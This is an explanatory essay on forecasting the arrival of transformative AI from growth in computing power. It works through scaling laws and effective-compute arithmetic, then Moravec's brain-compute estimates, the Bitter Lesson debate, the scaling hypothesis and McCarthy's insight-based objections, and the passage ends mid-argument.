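# Predicting transformative AI from raw computing power, and the limits of doing so

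## How a forecast from computing power works

Some forecasters try to predict when a technology will arrive from the growth of one measurable resource, which for artificial intelligence is usually computing power. The supply of computing power has grown quickly and fairly steadily for decades, so anyone who knew how much an advanced AI needs could extend the trend to estimate when that much would be available. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines in a 1976 essay, and the approach has since become one of the standard ways to forecast AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that the central estimates from such models put human-level general AI in the 2030s. The calculation is simple, and most of the disagreement is about its inputs.

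### Compute, algorithms and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.) The totals are so large that forecasters mostly talk in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP is a rise of two orders of magnitude. A factor smaller than ten is a fraction of an order of magnitude. For example, a factor of 4 is about 0.60 orders of magnitude, because 4 is roughly 10 to the power 0.60.

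Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A common approximation for language models is six FLOP times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers often don't disclose these figures, so larger runs may well exist.

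Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time someone runs it. Forecasters have traditionally counted training compute, but developers now also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

Many of these forecasts try to date the arrival of transformative AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, Holden Karnofsky defined the term in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Later forecasters often turned this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Both definitions describe an effect on the world, which can come long after the AI that causes it is built. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories switched to electricity. Software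 spreads faster than electric motors, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a calculation from compute can at best date the first system capable of causing such a change.

Developers can reach a given level of performance by using more and better chips or through algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, uses the name "software progress" instead because it also counts better training data. Forecasters combine chips and algorithms in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method needs only a third of the compute that an old one needed for the same result, then 10²⁵ FLOP spent with the new method are worth 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP spent with the old. An effective FLOP is therefore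 a FLOP at the algorithmic efficiency of a stated year. The multiplication also assumes that efficiency improves by the same factor for small and large models, which the essay notes is a simplification.

Compute owes much of its appeal as a yardstick to scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of real training runs, from which researchers predict a model's error given the compute, data and model size that went into it. In its simplest form, with compute alone:

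error = floor + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is training compute, a and b are positive constants, and the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes. For a language model, "error" measures how badly it predicts the next token. With made-up values of 2 for the floor, 100 for a and 0.1 for b, the error is 3.00 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.79 at 10²¹, 2.63 at 10²² and 2.50 at 10²³. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining gap between the error and the floor, and a thousandfold increase halves it. Forecasters count compute in orders of magnitude because the improvement depends on the factor by which compute grows.

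Bengio and colleagues report that such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They stress that these are observed patterns, which may fail at untested scales, and that a lower error does not necessarily bring a matching gain in usefulness. They give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

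### The three steps

In every forecast of this kind, the forecaster names the key resource, estimates how much of it the technology needs, and extrapolates the supply until it reaches that amount.

A forecast could treat training data or the number of able researchers, rather than compute, as the key resource. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a reason to use compute rather than data, which is that the need for data grows more slowly. Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, and the most efficient way to spend a growing budget is to increase both at about the same rate. The need for data then grows only as the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute needs about ten times the data. Compute is also more practical to use because chips, prices and budgets are easier to count than insights.

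The compute threshold is the amount of compute that a forecaster assumes to be enough for transformative AI, given a stated level of knowledge. The level of knowledge matters because better methods lower the threshold. Setting the threshold is the step with the least evidence behind it. Nobody has built a transformative AI, so there is no measured case to fit, and scaling laws relate compute to prediction error, which is very different from the ability to run a laboratory or a company. Sarma and colleagues note that the level of an input does not by itself determine what a system can do. Particular abilities can also appear abruptly while the average improves smoothly. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Forecasters therefore tend to base the threshold on other evidence, as the Biological Anchors forecast of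 2020 did with estimates of the computation in living brains.

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the usual breakdown of the supply of compute. The effective compute a developer can afford in a given year is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, multiplied by the dollars the developer will spend on one training run and by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a reference year. For example, a billion dollars at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar buys 10²⁷ FLOP, and if algorithms are twice as efficient as in the reference year, that makes 2 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

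The date follows from one line of algebra. Let effective compute stand at E today and grow by a factor g each year, so that after t years it is E × gᵗ. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives

years = log₁₀(T / E) / log₁₀(g)

The forecast divides the gap between the present level and the threshold, in orders of magnitude, by the number of orders of magnitude the supply gains each year. The factors behind the supply multiply together, so the logarithm of each can be added separately.

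### A worked example

Suppose that effective compute has to grow a millionfold before transformative AI is possible. That is a gap of six orders of magnitude. Suppose also that better hardware and higher spending together multiply physical compute by 4 each year, which is 0.60 orders of magnitude, and that algorithmic progress adds a factor of 3, or 0.48. Then

years = 6 / (0.60 + 0.48) ≈ 5.6

The millionfold gap is a made-up figure to illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured the actual gap, and a hundredfold or a billionfold would have worked as well. Starting from Grok 4's training run, a millionfold gap would put the threshold for transformative AI at 5 × 10³² FLOP with 2025 methods. The two growth rates are also assumptions, but they are close to published estimates.

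Because of the logarithm, even a large error in the threshold changes the forecast only slightly. A threshold ten times higher adds only 0.9 years, and one a thousand times higher adds 2.8. If the supply grows more slowly, each extra order of magnitude adds more years. The formula also assumes a constant growth rate, whereas the Biological Anchors model used curves that rise quickly and then level off. There is no neat formula for a changing rate, but the forecaster can apply the same principle by adding up the orders of magnitude gained each year until the total reaches six.

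### How fast the inputs are growing

Physical compute is the better-measured half. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold, so the assumed factor of 4 is at the cautious end.

Increased spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured total.

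Broader measures of compute are growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though that spending covers much besides training. If the largest runs keep growing faster than the supply of chips, they must use a rising share of all chips or last longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

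Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. The assumed factor of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also use a factor of 3. They multiply it by 1.5 for hardware and 2.5 for investment to get 11.25, then round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which they call conservative. Ho's essay gives a much higher best guess of tenfold a year for algorithms and data alone, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho admits that the guess might be different on another day.

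Put into the formula with the same invented gap of six orders of magnitude, these rates give quite different dates:

| Source of the rates | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | ×4 | ×3 | 5.6 |
| Genewein and colleagues, rounded to ×10 overall | ×3.75 | ×3 | 6.0 |
| Epoch AI, low end for algorithms | ×5 | ×2 | 6.0 |
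| Epoch AI, best guess for algorithms | ×5 | ×10 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, high end for algorithms | ×5 | ×50 | 2.5 |

### Three claims about power

People who say that computing power drives AI may mean any of three things, and the formula helps to tell them apart.

One claim is that computing power is sufficient, meaning that methods researchers already know would produce transformative AI if someone ran them with enough compute. A forecaster who believes this can drop the algorithmic term from the worked example and still get a date about ten years from now (6 / 0.60). New ideas could only bring that date forward. The claim is false if existing methods cannot produce some essential ability at any scale.

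A different claim is that computing power determines when advances happen. This can be true even if new ideas are indispensable, so long as the ideas arrive when the power does. Epoch AI lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress in its compute-based framework: theoretical insight, methods that become useful only once hardware is fast enough, and experiments that themselves use a great deal of compute. To the extent that progress comes from the last two, the 0.48 in the worked example is not independent of the 0.60, and a halt in hardware progress would shrink both. The claim would be weakened by a technology for which enough computing power was available decades before anyone had the necessary idea.

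The most modest claim is that developers need less insight when they have more computing power. Better methods likewise reduce the compute they need, so a range of combinations would suffice and there is no single threshold in physical FLOP. In the worked example, a thousandfold increase in physical compute closes the gap if algorithms become a thousand times as efficient, and a hundred-thousandfold increase closes it if they become ten times as efficient. Effective compute assumes this trade-off, since it multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. But a person can accept the trade-off and reject both of the stronger claims if they think that hardware cannot replace some minimum of insight and that nobody can predict when that insight will come.

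## The case that raw power sets the date

Proponents of the raw-power view think the arrival of advanced AI depends mainly on the supply of computing power, because researchers either have the necessary ideas already or will find them soon after the hardware is available. Moravec wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". He reached this conclusion in the early 1970s while working on computer vision at Stanford, where the laboratory's computer was far too slow to process camera images in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing.

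### Moravec's two estimates

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) opens with the evolution of intelligence in animals. Octopuses and vertebrates both descend from a hydra-like animal with a simple nerve net, so octopuses evolved their large brains and imaging eyes separately from vertebrates. Moravec took this as a sign that intelligence is easier to construct than people assume. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 version of the essay, he added that designing something as good as what evolution has produced can't be impossibly difficult.

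In his view, AI researchers lacked computing power more than theory. He compared them to the pioneers of flight. Flying is extremely hard with an engine that is too weak for its weight, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from.

To find out how much power was missing, Moravec compared the human nervous system with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which cost about half a million dollars when new. One comparison used vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated the eye as supplying a picture of a million pixels, about ten times a second. The visual cortex is roughly a thousand times thicker than the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He therefore assumed that the visual system performs a thousand operations on each picture,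 or 10,000 a second. A PDP-10 running carefully hand-written code needed at least 160 seconds for one. This gives

gap = 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec then divided the figure by ten, because a general-purpose computer can skip operations that a particular picture doesn't need, and rounded the result to 100,000.

The other comparison covered the whole nervous system and used a measure from information theory. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its power in bits per second is

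power = log₂(N) / t

Moravec assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't in any given millisecond. That makes 2 to the power 40 billion possible next states, so the brain's computing power is 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 4 × 10¹³ bits a second. Each microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 32 instructions on one of 16 registers and one of about 262,000 memory locations. Specifying that choice takes 27 bits, so the machine's maximum is 27 million bits a second. Moravec lowered this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, then allowed for disks and estimated at most about 10⁷. By these figures the brain is 4 million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a ratio Moravec called "about a million".

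The two results agree less well than they seem to. The vision estimate covers only part of the brain, so the estimate for the whole nervous system ought to be much larger. The neuron estimate also assumes that every neuron can switch independently every millisecond, so it measures how many states the brain could reach and is a poor measure of how much useful calculation it does. Moravec himself later abandoned the method. He told reviewers in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that counting switching events isn't very useful, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of computation.

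### The price forecast and what happened

In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small processor and some memory, which together were somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of these would have cost a billion dollars. Moravec wanted to know when they would cost a million dollars, which required prices to fall a thousandfold. His data showed prices falling steadily, tenfold every five years, and at that rate it would take 15 years. He forecast ten because he expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the first five years, as manufacturers put processors into cars, stoves and washing machines, and then by the usual tenfold in the next five. Similarly rapid falls had already happened with transistor radios and pocket calculators.

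Moravec's forecast required too large a burst of growth in computing power. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) found that computer performance grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. At that rate, performance grows about 80-fold in ten years and takes nearly 16 years to grow a thousandfold. Moravec's later writings contain enough prices to check the forecast more directly. The unit of computing power used here is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and a PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS.

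| Date | Machine | Price | Speed in MIPS | MIPS per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Moravec's 1976 forecast | $1 million | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1999 | Apple iBook | $1,600 | 500 | 310,000 |
| 2004 | Virginia Tech cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes | $6 million | 10,000,000 | 1,700,000 |

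A million MIPS cost a million dollars in about 2000 or 2001, some 15 years later than Moravec had forecast. The comparison is slightly unfair to him because his starting price covered only a processor and memory bought in bulk, while the later prices are for complete computers, and I have not adjusted for inflation.

 Counting in constant dollars would bring the date forward by a year or two.

The forecast of what the machines would do failed more clearly. In the 1978 version, Moravec thought his proposed system might make human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". When the hardware became affordable, nobody had a program that came close to achieving this with it. Either the threshold for human equivalence had been set too low or power wasn't enough, and Moravec concluded the former.

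### The 1998 revision

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the best-understood piece of nervous tissue. It performs about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. An efficient robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10 million × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

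Moravec's threshold rose a hundredfold over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he began with 10¹² operations a second, moved to 10¹³ in the 1980s when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and reached 10¹⁴ when he scaled by volume instead. Computing power per dollar was doubling every year in the late 1990s, so a hundredfold rise delayed the forecast by only about 6.6 years. In the worked example, where effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the same rise would delay it by 1.9 years.

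Moravec offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check on the estimate of a human brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the power, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match is a weak check.

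The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, a reviewer in the 1998 exchange, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because retinal neurons form a thin sheet while cortical neurons form a dense three-dimensional network. He made his own rough estimate from columns, which are groups of about 100 cortical neurons. With 100 million columns, 10¹⁴ links between them and 100 signals a second along each link, the brain handles 10¹⁶ events a second. At one instruction per event, that is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

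Moravec's 1998 forecast did well on computing speed but was much too optimistic about memory. He expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, and IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008. He also expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s. The Hopper chips that Nvidia launched in 2022 peak at about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, or roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second per $1,000. These operations are simple arithmetic on short numbers, so they aren't strictly equivalent to the instructions Moravec was counting. For memory, he wanted 100 terabytes, about a byte for each of the brain's synapses, but home computers typically have tens of gigabytes of working memory, thousands of times less.

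Moravec gave separate, later dates for what robots would be able to do. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he forecast robots with the mental abilities of a lizard by 2010, which owners could program for almost any simple chore, and a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. The 2010 forecast failed, as the robot vacuum cleaners on sale that year could do little besides vacuum. The 2040 forecast is still open.

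Hans Moravec was partly right about the order in which abilities would arrive. In 1998 he compared growing computing power to water rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Household robots have lagged far behind software that does mathematics, as he predicted. But social interaction looks misplaced, now that people hold long conversations with chatbots every day.

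### How power could replace insight

Computing power and ideas improved over the same decades, so the historical record can't show whether computing power caused the progress. Advocates therefore need to explain how it could have, and they have proposed several mechanisms.

The simplest argument is that faster computers let researchers test more ideas. Moravec wrote in 1976 that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but lacked the computing power to run them, and so spent their time looking for more efficient methods that might not exist. With more power they could try competing schemes and use the results to improve them. They could also write programs more quickly, because the programs wouldn't have to be efficient. He estimated that a program in interpreted Lisp, a convenient high-level language, needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as hand-written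 machine code, but took much less time to design.

Computing power can also change which methods are worth inventing. In 1998, Moravec gave the example of software that reads printed text. When ordinary computers ran at about 10 MIPS, programmers wrote the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Learning was a better idea, but it had little practical value until the hardware could support it.

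In the 1998 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power per researcher sets the pace, one shouldn't dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, the computer starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, AI arrives in year 20. If seven eighths of them lose their jobs and the money buys computers for the others, it could arrive in year 17. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have enough power in year 14.

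Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck and luck depends on the number of attempts. This is a large concession, because computing power can then set the date only while enough people are trying things. Hanson pointed out that the model now needed to include the number of attempts required, their cost, and how they depend on both researchers and machines. Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that under the conditions of the time power was "the pacing factor for AI".

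Computers can also search for designs themselves, as evolution did. Moravec put the number of survival experiments that produced natural intelligence at no more than about 10¹⁸. Trying every combination of parts quickly becomes impossible, but a designer can build in stages and accept a worse result. For example, a design with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million combinations. If the designer splits the choices into four groups of five and settles each group separately, only 4 × 32 = 128 combinations need testing, plus a little work to fit the groups together. The result will probably be bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design, but this matters less when computing power is cheap.

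Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2021 that a different effect may be more important: extra power makes more designs work. It won't necessarily rescue a particular failed design. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger. But with such an engine, an inventor could fly using many crude designs that would fail with a weaker one, so finding a working design would take less insight. Likewise, if human-level AI is very hard to build with as much compute as a brain uses, it may be easier with ten times as large a network and ten times as much training.

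Kokotajlo's own illustration shows that a designer with plenty of power still needs to understand control. It was a simple, overpowered aircraft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, but Kokotajlo later added a correction admitting that a low centre of gravity doesn't help.

Kokotajlo uses the same argument to answer people who point to the brain's complexity. The argument is that the brain would look just as it does now even if a simple network ten times its size were enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, cause difficulties at birth, and require a much longer childhood, which would give predators more chances. Evolution could add refinements with little extra burden, because natural selection was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations. Some of the brain's instincts may also exist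 to make animals pursue survival and reproduction, which adds nothing to their general ability.

In terms of probability, we would expect a complex brain whether or not a simple design would do:

P(complex brain | a simple design is enough) ≈ P(complex brain | a simple design is not enough)

An observation hardly changes the odds between two hypotheses that predict it about equally well. I find this argument convincing, but it only removes an objection.

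This argument provides no evidence that a simple design exists. A sceptic can still name an ability and argue that transformative AI needs it and that more compute won't soon supply it. Kokotajlo thought learning from little data was a good candidate, since people need far fewer examples than neural networks do, but was not yet persuaded.

### The Bitter Lesson

While Moravec argued from brains and computer prices, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), argued from the history of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He thinks that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, in one field after another. Researchers plan around the computers they have, so during a single project the best way to improve a program is often to add what they know about a subject such as chess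 or speech. This works at first, but the gains level off. Computing then becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes the elaborate one.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used statistical models that needed much more computation. Sutton singles out search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely as computation grows, and advises researchers to build in ways of discovering things instead of what people have already discovered.

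Sutton's claim is mainly about which methods work best. It supports forecasts from compute only if the best method is found soon after the compute becomes available, and Sutton doesn't measure that delay. Success in Go came 20 years later than in chess, and it depended on programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, too, someone had to find a way to use the computation. Sutton writes that it became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

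A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that researchers still relied on human ingenuity but applied it in different places. The leading image-recognition systems of the time were convolutional networks, whose designers built in the principle that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Making a network learn this from scratch would multiply the cost of training. People also chose the architecture and the training procedure, and labeled millions of images. Even so, the networks lacked things people take for granted. One network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, which no person would do because stop signs are red.

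Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts compared with the brain's 20, and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was slowing.

Some of these objections have not held up well. Networks with less built-in knowledge of images soon rivalled convolutional ones when they had enough data. High costs haven't stopped training runs from growing either, because companies have been willing to pay. But that growth has come mostly from higher spending, whereas Sutton's explanation relied on the falling price of computation. If companies stop raising their budgets, his reason for expecting "massively more computation" becomes much weaker.

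Brooks is still right on his main point, that every success needed human ingenuity, but this is a weaker objection to forecasts than to slogans about compute. A forecaster can accept it and still predict dates from compute, provided that enough capable people supply the ingenuity whenever the hardware makes it worthwhile. The forecast fails if transformative AI also needs something that ordinary, well-funded effort can't reliably produce.

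### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, sets out a version of the raw-power view specific to neural networks. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that they can enlarge and apply to almost any kind of data, they only need to train larger networks on more varied data with more compute. Increasingly sophisticated behaviour will follow, because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on so many different problems. Under the weak hypothesis, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, although compute helps them find each part and scale improves it.

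GPT-3 was the main evidence for the strong version. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and a similar design, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability nobody had built in. Gwern's explanation is that a network trained on little data can rely on memorised answers and superficial patterns. But with enough examples of addition, a table of memorised sums becomes larger and less accurate than a general procedure for adding, so training favours the procedure.

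Gwern also explains why better prediction of text might require understanding. Researchers can measure a model's error in bits per character, the average amount of information it needs to identify the next character. Learning which letters are common lowers the error from 8 bits to about 5, and learning words and grammar lowers it to about 2. After that, each gain is tiny. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with guessing, although any reader would notice the difference. People reach about 0.7 bits. To close the remaining gap, a model would have to keep track of causes, of who is alive or dead, and of what the people in a story are planning.

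Even if this is right, it doesn't establish how much compute is enough. Gwern admits that the necessary scale could have been absurdly large, or that the available text might have run out first. Gwern extrapolated the scaling law and estimated that a thousand times more compute would reduce GPT-3's error from 1.73 to 1.24 on a related measure, but answered "I don't know" when asked what new abilities that would bring.

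Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has held a similar view since 2017. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable. He reported that reinforcement learning now shows the same pattern as text prediction, with performance rising steadily each time training increases by a constant factor. His list includes more than compute, though. Someone has to assemble varied data and find a suitable objective, and Brooks would presumably count both as ingenuity.

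Sutton does not support this programme. Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutton the year before, paraphrased Sutton's objection that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and special training environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words when people hear far fewer, but guessed that this probably doesn't matter. Amodei placed training a model somewhere between human learning and the evolution that prepared the brain to learn. So two people who accept the Bitter Lesson can still disagree about whether the industry is scaling the right method.

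### What the view predicts

If algorithmic progress depends on computing power, a slowdown in hardware should slow it too. Suppose that in the worked example physical compute grows only twofold a year instead of fourfold, or 0.30 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.60. If algorithms improve independently of compute and continue to do so threefold a year, the millionfold gap closes in 6 / (0.30 + 0.48) ≈ 7.7 years. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on the growth of compute, its rate in orders of magnitude also halves, and the gap closes in 6 / (0.30 + 0.24) ≈ 11.1 years.

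If raw power sets the date, a field should also stall when its researchers get no additional power, however good their ideas are. Moravec thought this had happened to AI between 1960 and 1990. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful in that period, but spending on each AI machine fell from around $10 million to a few thousand dollars, so individual AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, and within a few years programs were recognising speech and steering cars across the country. Computer chess, for which computer companies lent their best machines, had progressed all along.

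Hanson thought that Moravec had picked favourable cases, since many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech precisely because these seemed to depend on computing power. They worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason for progress on those to follow hardware. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. Most human intelligence, he said, is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. Large language models have since given his answer some support, because they acquire their knowledge by using computing power to train on text.

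The scaling hypothesis also predicts that larger versions of known methods should gain abilities that critics expect to require a new idea. By contrast, *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning but would remain weak at such reasoning relative to their other abilities. By February 2026, Amodei was describing models that did PhD-level and professional work and had gone further still in programming. This counts against the sceptical forecast, but it less clearly confirms the strong scaling hypothesis, because developers had by then added large amounts of reinforcement learning to text prediction.

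Moravec also described what would prove him wrong. He wrote in 1999 that if greater power doesn't eventually lead to human-level abilities, people will find particular animal or human skills that nobody can reproduce in robots, even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. By his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, researchers have had that much power for well over a decade, and they still can't build a robot with the all-round dexterity of a child. This doesn't yet refute him, because he allowed until 2040 for the programs to catch up. But the longer researchers with ample hardware fail to reproduce such a skill, the harder it is to argue that a lack of computing power was holding them back.

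## The case that ideas set the date

The insight view holds that new ideas mainly decide when an advanced technology arrives, so growth in computing power alone does not predict the date. Moravec's own adviser, John McCarthy, promptly answered his essay with a page of objections from this view, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough.

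Both claims can be true if the compute threshold depends on what programmers know. With the right ideas, the laboratory might already have had enough computing power, while with the ideas of 1976 it might have needed more than a billion times as much, or no amount might have been enough. At the 55% yearly growth that Nordhaus measured, computing power takes about 47 years to increase a billionfold, so the difference in ideas could be worth at least that long.

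McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power. But he understood Moravec to favour neural networks because animals have them, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood. He called this reasoning a fallacy, since a designer can build things that evolution could never have reached. His objection was logically sound but a poor guide to what would work, since nearly all advanced AI now uses neural networks.

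### McCarthy's test

Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a way to check. Extra power only makes a program finish sooner, so a known brute-force solution should also work on a slow machine if its owner is willing to wait. By Moravec's figures, vision takes a thousand operations on each million-pixel picture, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for one operation. A single picture therefore takes

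1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds

or nearly two days. On the KL-10, a newer model, it would take 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate the solution on at least one picture. Nobody could.

This is a good test of whether researchers know a method, but it doesn't show whether they need computing power to find one. A researcher who waits two days for each result gets fewer than 200 results a year, and most of those will be failures.

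AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, supports both men's views. It needs roughly a billion operations to name the main object in a picture. A PDP-10 running a million operations a second could have done that in about twenty minutes, if it had somewhere to store the network's 60 million parameters. So McCarthy was right that the hardware of 1976 could do much more than anyone knew how to make it do. But training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the same PDP-10 16,000 years, so nobody could have trained it in 1976.

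### When extra speed buys almost nothing

Even a billionfold increase in computing power can leave a problem unsolved if the only known method is to try every possibility. Suppose a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, and a machine checks a million combinations a second. In a day it can check 86 billion, enough for 36 choices. Each extra choice doubles the work, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle 46 choices in a day. A machine a billion times faster can handle 66.

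If the problem has 100 choices, the original machine needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, and the machine that is a billion times faster still needs 40 million years. If the choices fall into ten independent groups of ten, Moravec's trick of settling each group separately cuts the work to 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 checks, and the original machine finishes in a hundredth of a second. The saving comes from knowing that the problem splits up, and a faster machine doesn't by itself provide that knowledge.

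Building an AI may not be this kind of problem. Scaling laws suggest that predicting text isn't, since each tenfold increase in compute has removed a similar share of the remaining error.

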